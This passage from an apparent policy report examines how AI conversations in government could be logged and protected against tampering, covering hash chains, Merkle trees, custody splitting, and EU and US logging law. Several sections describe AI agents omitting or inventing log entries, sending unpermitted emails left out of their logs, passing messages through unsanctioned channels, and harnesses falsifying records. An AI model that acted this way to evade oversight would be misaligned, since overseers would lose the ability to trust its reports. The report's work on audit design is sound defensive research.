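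In February 2026 Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to CISA requesting a list and copies of every document uploaded. He also asked for the review's findings and whether anyone had contacted OpenAI about removing the files (Grassley, 2026). He addressed the letter to Gottumukkala, and so asked the person whose conduct was in question to supply the evidence. An independently held log would have given the committee another source for it.

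This was also an easy case to detect, because Gottumukkala had official permission and the department had controls in place. Someone who photographs a document with a personal phone and uploads it from a personal account may never touch the agency's network, and running a downloaded model on a private laptop involves no contact with an outside AI service at all. Agencies can ban phones from secure rooms and make the approved model good enough that staff have little reason to use another. Neither measure will stop a determined plotter, but if the restricted model is much more capable than public chatbots, he would get less help from a public one.

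### Gaps inside the approved system

Even on the approved platform, users may be able to keep conversations out of the log by using temporary chats or a delete button that also removes the archived copy. People trying to hide misuse have the strongest reason to use these features. The operator can prevent this by capturing conversations on the model server, which ordinary users don't control. Administrators may still be able to turn off logging there, so the system should record any change to that setting, preferably in an archive that another office runs.

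The log can miss what people say and do outside the conversation with the model. The official's superior could stand behind her and dictate the prompt, and the log would name only her. It also wouldn't show whether she read the answer aloud in a meeting or handed someone a printed copy. If she speaks to the model, software may turn her words into text before the model receives them, and the log will contain any transcription errors. Keeping the audio would let investigators check the transcript, but the operator would then have a second sensitive file to protect.

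Some AI systems also save notes about a user and add them to requests in later sessions. The official might explain her plan in March, then in May type only "update the usual list". A log of the May session would make little sense without the note from March. The operator therefore has to record each note when the system saves it and again when the model receives it, because the system may have rewritten it in between. If users can delete their notes, the archive needs its own copies.

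Agents that work together leave a more scattered record. One agent may divide a task among several others, which finish and shut down within minutes, and each may write its own log. Bengio and colleagues make whoever runs the software that coordinates the agents responsible for keeping those records coherent. That rule is sensible inside one facility but harder to apply when agents belong to different agencies or suppliers and no single operator coordinates them.

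Agents can also communicate through channels not designed for the purpose, as OpenAI's agents did on an unsanctioned message board in July 2026. For example, one agent can leave a note in a shared file for another to read. The tool log would show only that one program wrote to the file and another opened it. To recognise the exchange as a message, an investigator would have to read the version of the file that existed at the time.

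## Protecting the record from alteration

Once the official's conversation is in the archive, several parties might want to change it. The archive's administrator could delete it as a favour or for money. Her superior could order her to delete it and call the order routine housekeeping. A network intruder could remove traces of the break-in. An AI agent that can write to its own log could leave out a tool call or invent one.

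These threats differ in when the record stops being trustworthy. Everything the system wrote before the intruder gained access is sound. The administrator and the superior control the archive from its first day. The agent writes the entries, so an honest version may never have existed. Cryptography is most useful against the intruder. It works against the administrator and the superior only if somebody outside their control helps, and it does very little against an agent that writes false entries.

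Cryptography cannot stop anyone from destroying a disk. In the late 1990s, Schneier and Kelsey pointed out in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* that no cryptographic method can prevent deletion. At best, it guarantees that someone can detect the deletion later. Engineers call a log with this property tamper-evident.

### Hash chains

A hash function computes a short code from a text, and the code has the same length however long the text is. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 32 bytes, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one letter of the text produces a completely different code. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code, or to recover an unknown text from its code.

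A hash chain stores a code with each log entry and computes it from that entry and the code before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

Here H is the hash function, h(i) is the code for entry i, and h(0) is an agreed starting value such as zero. Each code therefore depends on its own entry and every earlier one.

A toy function that anyone can check by hand shows how this works. It multiplies the previous code by 7, adds the values of the letters in the new entry (a = 1 to z = 26), and keeps the last three digits. An administrator might later change "last" to "first" in the second entry.

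| Entry | Original calculation | Original code | Calculation after the change | New code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. official uploads plan | 7 × 0 + 192 | 192 | 7 × 0 + 192 | 192 |
| 2. model puts lawyers last | 7 × 192 + 280 = 1,624 | 624 | 7 × 192 + 300 = 1,644 | 644 |
| 3. official saves file | 7 × 624 + 159 = 4,527 | 527 | 7 × 644 + 159 = 4,667 | 667 |

If the administrator changes only the word, anyone who repeats the calculation gets 644 for the second entry but finds 624 in the archive. If he corrects that code too, the third entry's code no longer matches. To hide the change, he has to recalculate every code from the altered entry to the end of the log, which a computer can do quickly. The chain is then consistent again but ends in 667, so only someone who wrote down the original final code, 527, beforehand can detect the change.

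With the toy function, he could also look for a different false wording whose letters add up to 280, and nobody would notice. SHA-256 prevents this, but he could still recalculate the codes. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a permission system for AI agents with a hash-chained log, acknowledges that only an outside copy of a code can expose a privileged user who rewrites the whole log. Its software therefore lets operators export the latest code to separate storage.

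Schneier and Kelsey added a defence against intruders. The logging machine shares a secret key with a trusted machine elsewhere. After writing and sealing each entry, the logging machine replaces the key with its hash and erases the old key. An intruder who takes over at 14:06 finds only the key for the next entry. He cannot run the hash function backwards to get the earlier keys, so he cannot read the entries from 14:05 or forge replacements. The trusted machine still has the starting key and can derive all the others, so it can check the whole log. The scheme protects much less against an administrator who kept a copy of the starting key.

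### Merkle trees

A long hash chain is slow to check. To prove that one entry belongs to it, the operator has to supply every link from that entry to the end. Crosby and Wallach calculated in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009) that this could take 800 MB for a randomly chosen entry in a log of 80 million. Their prototype arranged the hashes in a tree, which reduced the proof to 3 KB.

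The structure is a Merkle tree. Software hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. The following tree has seven entries, as in the worked example in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021), a technical standard for public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. In the tree, e1 to e7 are the hashes of the entries.

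```
                 root
               /      \
             X          Y
           /   \      /   \
          P     Q    R     e7
         / \   / \  / \
       e1  e2 e3 e4 e5 e6
```

Suppose the official's conversation is entry 4 and an inspector already holds the root. To show that her transcript is genuine, the operator gives the inspector three hashes, e3, P and Y, which form an inclusion proof. The inspector hashes the transcript to get e4, combines it with e3 to get Q, combines P with Q to get X, and combines X with Y. If the result matches the root, the log contains her exact transcript. The inspector can check this without seeing anyone else's conversation, and a hash chain would need more data to provide the same proof.

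Each hash in the proof takes the inspector one level up the tree, and each level up roughly doubles the number of entries below. If each of the 57 million prompts reported for GenAI.mil had its own entry, the proof would need at most 26 hashes, because 2²⁶ is about 67 million. At 32 bytes each, the hashes would total at most 832 bytes.

A consistency proof shows that a log has changed only by having new entries added to the end. Suppose the inspector wrote down the root, X, when the log had four entries. The log now has seven entries and a new root. The operator sends a hash, Y, and the inspector checks that X and Y together produce the new root. If they do, nobody has altered, removed or reordered the first four entries. The proof is longer when the old entries do not form a complete subtree. Going from three entries to seven, for example, takes four hashes. For a log of 57 million entries,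 the standard's upper limit comes to 27 hashes, which is under 1 KB.

### What the mathematics cannot show

A valid proof does not show that every exchange reached the log, and exchanges can be missed at any of the capture points. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives an invented example of a firm whose AI agent emails documents to outsiders. The agent's log is signed and hash-chained and passes every check, but it lists three emails with attachments, while the firm's mail gateway recorded four.

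Zhao proves that sealing a log cannot reveal what was left out of it. The proof compares two possible histories. In one, the agent sent two emails, both with permission. In the other, it also sent a third without permission and left it out of the log. The log is identical in both, so someone who reads only the log cannot tell whether every email had permission. Signatures, hash chains and hashes held by outsiders do not help, because they cover only the entries the agent's side handed over. A single authenticated email can show that the agent acted without permission if a complete record of permissions contains none for that email. Showing that the agent had permission for every email requires an independent record that would have caught any violation.

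Designers of such logs know about this gap. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another system for sealing AI agents' records, lists completeness as a non-goal.

Hashes cannot show whether an entry was true when it was written. Schneier and Kelsey observed that an attacker who controls the logging machine can make it write whatever he wants. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the AI version of this problem in the harness, the software that runs an agent and usually also writes its log. They added a hash chain to a coding agent's harness and made the harness falsify the log as it wrote. It left out a reply from the model in 14 runs and added a sentence the model had never produced in another 14. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

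Records can also lose material by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call per turn. When a model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. For this and one similar reason, 19 of the 28 records it wrote with one model were missing calls, although they looked orderly and complete.

Comparing records with a second record detected alterations more reliably than careful reading did. In another test, Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 records. One AI reader flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the unaltered ones. Human readers, deciding by majority in groups of three, flagged 37% and 10%. The researchers then used their own software to keep a ledger, outside the harness, of what passed between the harness and the model. In a new set of runs, comparing records with this ledger caught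 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

That is strong evidence for having a second writer, but the researchers made the alterations themselves and controlled the ledger. In a government, a minister who controls both the harness and the ledger could make their records agree.

### Keeping the log away from the agent

The easiest part of custody is preventing the agent from editing its own record. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes a way to do this for agents that write software. A collector records each session and sends the log to a separate store. When the work is finished, the collector signs a statement that lists the result, the person responsible and the hash of every session log from the work that produced the result. The agent's tools cannot access the store or the signing key.

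Before the software goes live, a checkpoint fetches the statement, verifies the signature and compares each log with its hash. If anything is missing or does not match, the checkpoint blocks the release. This gives the people who want the release a reason to keep the logs intact. In the official's case, the network could block her agent's timetable unless the session that produced it was on file. But the checkpoint could not stop her from reading the timetable on screen and phoning the nine people on it.

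Both authors work for JFrog, a software company, and they describe a design but report no use of it in practice. They acknowledge that a valid signature does not show that the statement includes every relevant fact or that its claims are true.

### Splitting custody among people

Keeping the agent out of the log store does not stop the people who run the store from altering the record. One old remedy is storage that accepts new entries but cannot change existing ones, such as a write-once disk. Paper also works. Schneier and Kelsey mention that Cliff Stoll attached a printer to a networked computer while hunting an intruder. A printout protects the record from a remote intruder, but not from an administrator in the same building, who can burn it. Crosby and Wallach noted in their slides that write-once devices that rely on software are secure only if they work as advertised.

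A facility can also have separate offices administer the model and the archive, with neither able to access the other's system. An administrator who wants to delete the official's conversation then needs an accomplice in the other office to remove the matching server records. This arrangement fails if both offices report to a superior who wants the conversation deleted. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the general point that logs kept under a single authority may reveal tampering but still require everyone to trust the operator.

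Outside witnesses reduce the need to trust the log's operator. A witness regularly receives and keeps the latest root, a hash that summarizes the whole log. Whenever a new root arrives, the witness demands a consistency proof, which shows that the earlier entries are unchanged. An inspector general, a court and a legislative committee could each do this with an ordinary computer. But Crosby and Wallach argue that if the operator knows nobody will examine an entry, he can change it without being caught, so the log is not tamper-evident. Their scheme needs at least one incorruptible auditor.

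An operator could also keep two versions of the log, show one to the inspector general and the other to the committee, and give each of them valid proofs. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their standard but do not specify a remedy in it. Witnesses can detect this by comparing the roots they received, which takes seconds, or the operator can publish each root where everyone sees the same one.

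The interval between roots also matters, because if the operator hands over a root once a day, an administrator has up to a day to rewrite the newest entries unnoticed. Schneier and Kelsey say designers should set the interval according to how often they expect an attack. There is little reason to use a long interval for a high-stakes system, since a root every minute takes up only about 46 KB a day.

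A head of government can give orders to every office in the executive, so at least one witness, such as a legislative committee, has to be outside it. The head of government could still order the facility to stop sending root hashes, but the committee would notice within minutes that they had stopped arriving. If the archive were wiped on the same authority, the committee could use its hash to prove that records were missing, but not to find out what they contained. That requires a full copy, so the strongest arrangement keeps one in another branch of government.

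Whoever holds a copy of the log can check it for alteration without being able to read it. In Schneier and Kelsey's design, the hash chain is computed over the encrypted entries, so the holder can verify every link without decrypting them. A legislature could store the encrypted log while a court held the keys. Ministries would object, with some justification, that this gives foreign spies a second target, which the legislature would have to guard.

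Most records have a retention period, so the log must allow for lawful deletion. *aiAuthZ* erases the encrypted text of old entries but keeps their hashes, so the chain still passes its checks. The software also adds each erasure to the chain. A superior could misuse this to erase the official's transcript early, but the log would show the date, and witnesses could ask why the transcript was erased before its retention period ended.

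### Publishing a hash from a classified network

A classified facility can give outsiders a root hash because the hash contains no readable text, and nobody can recover 57 million conversations from its 32 bytes. The published summary in the certificate standard contains little more than the root hash, a time and the number of entries.

An outsider can sometimes guess a short entry from its hash. If he knows that an answer was either "approve" or "refuse", he can hash both words and see which one matches. The root alone would not let him do this, but an inclusion proof contains the hash of a neighbouring entry, which might be the short one. The operator can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it.

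The number of entries can also reveal sensitive information. If it jumps suddenly at a military facility, a foreign intelligence service might infer that an operation is coming. The operator could publish only the root at fixed times and give the count only to witnesses with security clearance, or add dummy entries to hide the jump.

A hash can leave the classified network without a cable to the outside. Schneier and Kelsey suggested sending couriers with diskettes or having a person read the hash over the telephone, and 64 characters are short enough for either. Security officers might worry that a spy could pass off 32 bytes of stolen information as a hash, since both look random. A cleared witness could rule that out by recalculating the root from the archive. This reasoning is based on public certificate logs and research prototypes, and a classified network might present obstacles that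 did not arise in either.

### The Nixon tapes

The White House recordings of President Richard Nixon show how much a record's protection depends on who has custody of it. The Secret Service installed the equipment on 16 February 1971 at Nixon's request, according to the Nixon Library (2019). The Miller Center's *Nixon Secret White House Recordings* recounts that his chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, and an aide, Alexander Butterfield, chose a voice-activated system because they expected Nixon to forget a manual switch. The system was also linked to the device that tracked which room the president was in. As a result, it captured nearly all his conversations in the rooms it covered, including those he later regretted.

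Nixon's taping system was much better at recording conversations than at protecting the recordings. The Nixon Foundation notes that Secret Service staff swapped out the tapes and stored them in the White House basement. According to the Nixon Library (2021), only nine people knew of the system, so for more than two years nobody else could have noticed a missing reel.

Butterfield told Senate investigators about the secret tapes on 13 July 1973, during their inquiry into the 1972 burglary of the Democratic Party's offices in the Watergate building. He repeated it at a televised hearing three days later. The special prosecutor, Archibald Cox, sought nine tapes through the courts. Nixon refused to hand them over and had Cox fired that October. The following April he released more than 1,200 pages of edited transcripts, which a House committee rejected. In July 1974 the Supreme Court ordered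 him to surrender the recordings. On one of them, Nixon and Haldeman planned to have the CIA obstruct the FBI's investigation. Nixon resigned four days after its release. He had claimed the tapes as his own property, and the Presidential Records Act later prevented his successors from making the same claim.

By then the court knew that one tape had a gap of 18.5 minutes in a conversation between Nixon and Haldeman on 20 June 1972, three days after the burglary. Nixon's secretary, Rose Mary Woods, said that she had accidentally recorded over about five minutes while answering the telephone, and denied responsibility for the rest. A panel of experts found that someone had erased the tape in at least five separate segments, working the recorder's controls by hand. Nobody has established who did it. Nobody kept a list of who had taken tapes out until July 1973, when General John Bennett took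 custody of them and started one on his own initiative.

If the recordings had been digital and a court had received a hash of each reel on the day it came off the machine, the judge could have confirmed the alteration in seconds instead of waiting until May 1974 for the panel's final report. New hashes at each handover would have narrowed down when the alteration happened. If Bennett's list had started two years earlier, it would also have narrowed down who could have done it. With a separate hash for each passage, the House committee could have checked that the passages Nixon released were genuine and seen how many he had held back.

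A second copy of the reel in a courthouse safe would have preserved the words lost in the 18½-minute gap in the Nixon White House tapes. A hash could not have restored them, and the National Archives failed to recover them in its last attempt, in 2003.

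## Laws and security rules that require logging

Governments that run AI systems face some logging requirements, most of which concern events rather than the text of conversations. The European Union's AI Act will require logs from some government systems from December 2027, but it exempts systems that serve only military or national security purposes. In the United States, general security rules require agencies to log events on their computers and to be able to monitor staff on classified networks. The Army's instruction to retain prompts and answers goes further, but it is based on the Federal Records Act, which protects government records in general.

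### What a high-risk system must be able to log

The AI Act's logging duties apply only to "high-risk" AI systems, a label that depends mainly on a system's purpose rather than its capabilities. Annex III lists uses such as deciding who receives public benefits, weighing evidence for the police and examining asylum claims. A chatbot that helps officials write emails is not high-risk, even if its underlying model could plan a coup.

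An ordinary chatbot can become a high-risk system if someone uses it for a new purpose. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a body that makes such a change to a general-purpose system counts as its "provider", the Act's term for whoever develops a system or puts it into service under its own name (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a consolidated text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026). A ministry that began to decide benefit claims with its office chatbot would therefore take on the provider's duties in addition to those it already has as a "deployer", a body that uses a system. The original supplier must normally help with documents and technical access, unless it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The ministry could then have to keep logs from software it cannot change.

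*Article 12*, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people notice when a system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, or when someone has substantially modified it. They must also help the provider monitor the system after release and the deployer monitor its operation.

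The article does not mention prompts, answers or transcripts. It lists minimum log contents for only one use, remote biometric identification, such as finding a wanted person's face in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the people who verified the result, and the input data that led to a match. The legislators could specify content when they wanted it logged, and they specified only this input data.

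The narrower reading fits the wording of Article 12 better, but there is a reasonable argument for a broader one, which fits the article's purpose. Under the broader reading, the provider of a language-based system must make it possible to record at least some of the words. Suppose a benefits chatbot wrongly tells disabled applicants that they do not qualify. Those sessions would look normal in a log of times and model versions, and nobody could spot the danger without the text. The Commission has to issue guidelines on how Article 12 applies, and it could settle the question there.

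Article 12 also has little to do with misuse by insiders. Its purposes mostly concern whether the system works properly, and a system that works properly may still help a plotter. If the Act applied to the official with the emergency plan, an events-only log might show that her agent searched a directory and saved a file, but not that the timetable put the legal office last.

### Who keeps the logs, and for how long

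Providers must keep the logs their systems generate automatically "to the extent such logs are under their control" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). Paragraph 6 of *Article 26* (European Commission) places the same duty on deployers. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, most likely data protection law, provides otherwise.

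The ten-year periods elsewhere in the Act cover technical documentation, certificates and similar papers, not logs, according to Osborne Clarke's text. The six-month period for logs is a minimum. If people have a year to appeal against a benefits decision, a ministry would struggle to argue that deleting the log after six months suits the system's purpose.

The condition about control means that each party has to keep only the logs it controls. If a model runs on a ministry's own network and the supplier keeps no copy, only the ministry has to keep logs. If the supplier runs the model and gives the ministry no access to the logs, only the supplier does. Neither article requires anyone to obtain logs that somebody else holds, so a ministry that wants its own copy has to require one in the contract.

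The articles also don't explicitly require deployers to keep logging switched on. Article 12 requires a system to be capable of logging, and Articles 19 and 26 require people to keep the logs it generates, but a deployer who switched logging off would have no logs to keep. Switching it off would probably breach Article 26, which requires deployers to monitor the system and follow the provider's instructions for use, but how clear that duty is depends on the instructions. Each member state also decides whether its public bodies can be fined under the Act, so a ministry that breaks these rules may not face a fine.

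### The new dates

Nobody has to comply with these articles yet. The duties for the uses in Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later. The new text, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute reproduces in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sets the start at 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products, such as lifts and medical devices, that already have their own EU safety laws. The regulation did not change the wording of the logging articles.

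Many government systems will have longer to comply. A high-risk system already in service when the duties start is exempt unless its design changes significantly. If the system is intended for use by public authorities, its providers and deployers must still comply by 2 August 2030. A ministry that introduced a system in November 2027 and did not change its design could therefore run it for more than two and a half years without a logging duty under the Act.

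### The national security exclusion

Even in 2030, the Act will not cover the systems for which logs matter most. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies whoever runs the system, including a company that operates a model for an army.

The word "exclusively" limits this exclusion. *Recital 24*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, explains how, though a recital only guides interpretation and creates no duties of its own. Under the recital, a supplier that offers one system to both an army and a welfare office has to comply with the Act, although the Act does not cover the army's own use. If an intelligence agency lends its model to the police for a criminal inquiry, the Act covers that use, and the police have to make sure the model complies. The Act does not cover an army's use of a civilian tool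 for defence.

It can be hard to tell whether the Act covers a task. The official's plan to take over a city's networks might be national defence or public security, which the Act does cover. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou argued in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) that EU case law defines the two in similar terms. The court separates them by how serious and specific the threat is, which a developer cannot know when it builds a system and puts it on sale.

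Even if the Act covered the official's work, the model might not be high-risk, because planning to control telephone networks does not clearly match any use in Annex III. In that case, nobody would have to log the conversation.

The Act also excludes AI systems and models that exist solely for scientific research and development, along with most testing before release. A state project that used its own models only to build better ones could therefore stay outside the logging rules, even without claiming a national security purpose. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear that someone might insert a secret loyalty into the next model during this kind of work.

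Vogiatzoglou thinks a court might narrow the AI Act's national security exclusion. In its 2020 *La Quadrature du Net* ruling, the EU's Court of Justice held that the national security exception in EU law covers what a state does by itself, but that EU rules still apply when a state imposes duties on private companies. The AI Act's exclusion doesn't make this distinction, and she argues that the court's case law takes precedence over it. Such a ruling could matter a great deal because governments rely heavily on commercial suppliers.

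The argument is weaker when a ministry buys a model and runs it on its own computers. The 2020 case concerned laws that made telecoms and internet companies retain data about their customers or pass it to the authorities, and such a ministry imposes no comparable duty on anyone. Until somebody brings a case, operators can rely on the exclusion as written, and any duty to log will have to come from national law.

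Vogiatzoglou adds that EU data protection law may still apply when a security agency uses personal data that a private company or the police first collected. One part of that law has a logging rule.

### The older duty on police databases

The Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 governs how police and other criminal justice authorities handle personal data. Article 25 requires member states to make these authorities log six kinds of operation in their automated systems: collection, alteration, consultation, disclosure, combination and erasure. Logs of consultation and disclosure must make it possible to establish when and why each took place and, as far as possible, who consulted or disclosed the data and who received it.

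If a detective asks an AI system to summarise a suspect's file, the directive requires a log showing that she consulted the file, when and why. The log does not have to include her question or the summary. The directive's logs cover what people do with other people's data, whereas the AI Act's logs are mainly about how a system behaves.

Unlike the AI Act, the directive requires a reason for each consultation. The sample log entry for the official's request has no field for one. Reasons are harder to supply when an agent does the searching. If the detective's agent opens 400 files in a minute, each counts as a consultation, and "the agent thought it might be relevant" is a weak justification. Police forces could record the detective's original purpose for all 400, but the log would then not show that the agent had opened files she never needed.

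Article 25 sets no retention period. Authorities may use the logs only for checking that the processing was lawful, monitoring themselves, protecting the data, and criminal proceedings. They must show the logs to the data protection supervisor on request. Member states could give older systems more time to comply, but the last possible extension ended on 6 May 2026. The directive does not apply to activities outside the scope of EU law, so national security is exempt here too, though the same dispute about private companies applies.

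### Event logs in US agencies

The United States has no general counterpart to Article 12. AI platforms instead fall under security rules that apply to all government computers. The most specific is memorandum M-21-31, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office, issued in August 2021. Russian intelligence had recently broken into several agencies through SolarWinds software, and investigators had found that many logs were missing or too short.

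M-21-31 lists the kinds of logs an agency must keep, including those from cloud services, operating systems, databases and login systems. A typical entry has a time, an event type, a user name, the addresses of the computers involved and, where appropriate, the command that someone ran. Agencies must keep most logs for 12 months in storage they can search quickly and for another 18 months in slower storage. They must keep full copies of network traffic for only 72 hours.

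An agency can meet these requirements without saving any conversations. The log would show that the official signed in at 14:02 and contacted the model's server at 14:06. OMB wrote the memo more than a year before ChatGPT came out and used "command" to mean a command to an operating system, though one could argue that the word also covers an instruction to an AI agent. The copies of network traffic might contain her prompt if the agency decrypts them, but an inspector would have to ask for it within three days.

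Other federal security guidance treats content similarly. The catalogue of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes "session audit", which allows an agency to record what a user sees and types. NIST leaves it out of the standard sets of controls for ordinary federal systems, so agencies can choose whether to adopt it.

Compliance with M-21-31 has been poor. Agencies were supposed to reach the memo's highest tier by August 2023, but only three of 23 had done so by then, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress. Seventeen had not reached the lowest tier. OMB can rewrite or withdraw the memo, including its retention periods, without a vote in Congress.

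Under federal law, most of OMB's security powers do not apply to "national security systems". These include classified systems and systems critical to military or intelligence missions. A system for routine work such as payroll, logistics or personnel management does not count as mission-critical. GenAI.mil is unclassified, and it is not obvious whether it counts as mission-critical, because its users do a great deal of routine work but the department also promotes it for military tasks. The memo plainly does not cover a restricted model on a classified network.

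### Monitoring people on classified networks

Classified networks have a separate rule that covers content much more extensively. President Obama signed Executive Order 13587 in October 2011, after an Army intelligence analyst gave hundreds of thousands of government documents to WikiLeaks. The order requires every agency that runs or uses a classified network to have a programme for detecting insider threats. It remains in force until a president revokes it.

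Minimum standards from 2012 require these programmes to be able to monitor what users do on all classified networks. Staff with security clearances must sign a statement acknowledging the monitoring, and a banner on the screen reminds them of it. In 2014 the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security policy for these networks, set out the technical requirements in Directive 504. Agencies must be able to record keystrokes, capture screens, track files when someone renames or moves them, and collect the full content of applications, including email and chat. They must also be able to link this data to a named person.

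The committee was thinking of chats between people, but its wording is broad enough to cover chats with a model. If the official works on a US classified network, her agency should be able to capture both her prompt and the model's answer. This rule comes closer to requiring a transcript than any other discussed here.

User activity monitoring still falls short of mandatory logging. The policies require agencies to be able to monitor users, but leave them some choice over what triggers a closer look. One agency might save every exchange with a model, while another might start recording only after an official had copied an unusual number of files. The monitoring also happens on the user's side, so it has the same gaps as any software on the official's own computer. Directive 504 defines user activity monitoring in terms of what an individual does, and that definition poorly fits an agent that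 works for an hour with nobody at the keyboard.

The programme is meant to detect staff who betray the agency, and the agency's head is responsible for running it, so it offers little protection against a plot by the agency's leaders.

### The defence acts

Congress could directly require logs of military AI use. It sets much of its military AI policy through the annual National Defense Authorization Act, but the act for fiscal year 2026 does not seem to contain such a requirement. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists no logging duty, and neither does *The NDAA*, a longer commentary by Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), published by LawAI.

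The act mostly orders the War Department to write policies, so a logging rule could still appear in one of them. Section 1512 calls for a cybersecurity and governance policy for all the department's AI, covering dangers such as unauthorised access and jailbreaks (tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards). Section 1513 calls for security requirements for AI contractors that address insider threats. Under the same section, the department must weigh the benefits of these requirements against the harm of slowing AI down, and it might give logging little weight. Basumallik and his coauthors quote a January 2026 memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that includes the line "speed wins".

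Section 1533 creates a team to assess the department's AI models. The team's assessment framework is due in June 2027, and the team has until January 2028 to assess the major systems. The act defines a major system as one with at least 500 users a year in the department, and excludes systems used only for research, development or testing. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems might have very few users. It is unclear whether the framework covers those systems. The threshold would be a poor way to choose which systems to log, because it would exclude a restricted model that 40 people use to plan operations.

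The defence policy bills for the 2027 fiscal year come somewhat closer to requiring logs. The House version, which passed by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July 2026, would set up a programme to identify, track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The Senate Armed Services Committee's summary of the Senate version includes a central repository for incident reports, security standards for AI agents, and a briefing on the department's evaluation of "real-time audit capabilities". A programme that collects reports of past incidents would work much better with logs, but neither description mentions a duty to keep them.

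The House committee's draft would also require procedures to identify the commanders or operators who authorise, supervise and end the use of force by autonomous or AI-enabled systems. The department could hardly do that without some record of who approved what. But a signed, timestamped approval might be enough, and it would not include what the commander had asked the model beforehand.

Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that negotiators were close to publishing the final text of the act, so it was not yet clear whether the act would require logs.

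### The rules compared

The US entries follow the orders and memos as first issued.

| Rule | Who must comply | What they log | Retention period | National security exemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI, from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028; existing systems for public authorities by 2 August 2030 | Events relevant to risks and monitoring; full text not plainly required | At least six months, unless other law provides otherwise | Yes, for exclusively military, defence or national security use |
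| Law Enforcement Directive, Article 25 | Police and other criminal justice authorities, through national law | Six kinds of operation on personal data; for consultation and disclosure, also the time, reason and, where possible, the people involved | None in the directive | Yes, for activities outside EU law |
| OMB memorandum M-21-31 | US federal agencies | Security events; some copies of network traffic | 12 months plus 18 months in slower storage; 72 hours for full traffic | Yes, for national security systems |
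| Executive Order 13587, with the 2012 standards and Directive 504 | US agencies that run or use classified networks | Ability to capture keystrokes, screens, files and application content, including chat | None in the order | No; the order exists for classified networks |
| FY2026 defence act | War Department and intelligence agencies | No logging duty in the published summaries | None | Not applicable |
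| FY2027 defence bills | War Department | Incident reports; in the House draft, who was responsible for uses of force | None in the published summaries | Not applicable |

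## When a logged conversation becomes a government record

A US federal agency may destroy a federal record only under a schedule, approved by the National Archives, that sets how long the agency must keep each kind of record. Material that isn't a record, such as an employee's rough notes, needs no schedule, so records law lets the agency delete it at any time. If most of its staff's AI conversations aren't records, an agency could therefore build a complete, tamper-evident log of them and lawfully delete most of it the next day.

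Other duties may also apply to a logged conversation. A court can order an agency to keep files for a lawsuit, and security rules set their own retention periods for event logs. Freedom-of-information law has a separate test, based on whether the agency created or obtained the material and controls it, according to the National Law Review's *Are ChatGPT Records Subject to FOIA?* But most office conversations with a chatbot involve no lawsuit, and the general security rules do not clearly cover their text. Whether anyone has to keep those conversations usually depends on whether they count as government records.

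### The National Archives' test

The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* explains how agencies should apply the term "federal record" to AI materials. Fischer (2026), the government's acting chief records officer, sent it to agency records officers on 21 August as memorandum AC 11.2026. It starts from the premise that using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record.

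The Federal Records Act defines a record as recorded information, in any format, that meets two conditions. An agency must have made or received it under federal law or in connection with public business. The agency must also have preserved it, or it must be "appropriate for preservation", either as evidence of what the government did or because the data in it are informative. The memo goes through the main terms:

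- **Made** means that agency staff or contractors created the information in the course of their official duties. A prompt that an official types at work should meet this condition easily.
- **Received** means that staff accepted or collected it in the course of those duties. An answer that merely sits on an outside platform such as ChatGPT or Claude has not necessarily reached the agency in this sense. It has if somebody downloads it, or otherwise captures it in an agency system, and uses it for official purposes.
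- **Preserved** means filed or stored in some systematic way. Staff who use AI to search for documents under a freedom-of-information request, for example, may have to save their prompts in the case file, because the agency might later have to explain the search in a sworn declaration.
- **Appropriate for preservation** covers material that the agency ought to keep even if it has no policy for doing so. If the agency decides that it needs the material for legal or business reasons, it should treat the material as a record.

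That last definition is a little circular. An agency must keep its records, but whether something is a record depends partly on whether the agency thinks it needs to keep it.

The memo then lists six circumstances that suggest material is a record: the agency used it in official business, relied on it in a decision, circulated it, integrated it into its systems, had control over it, or must keep it for another business or legal reason. The memo doesn't rank these factors or specify how many are enough. It leaves the decision mainly to each agency, which can ask the Archives for advice on individual cases.

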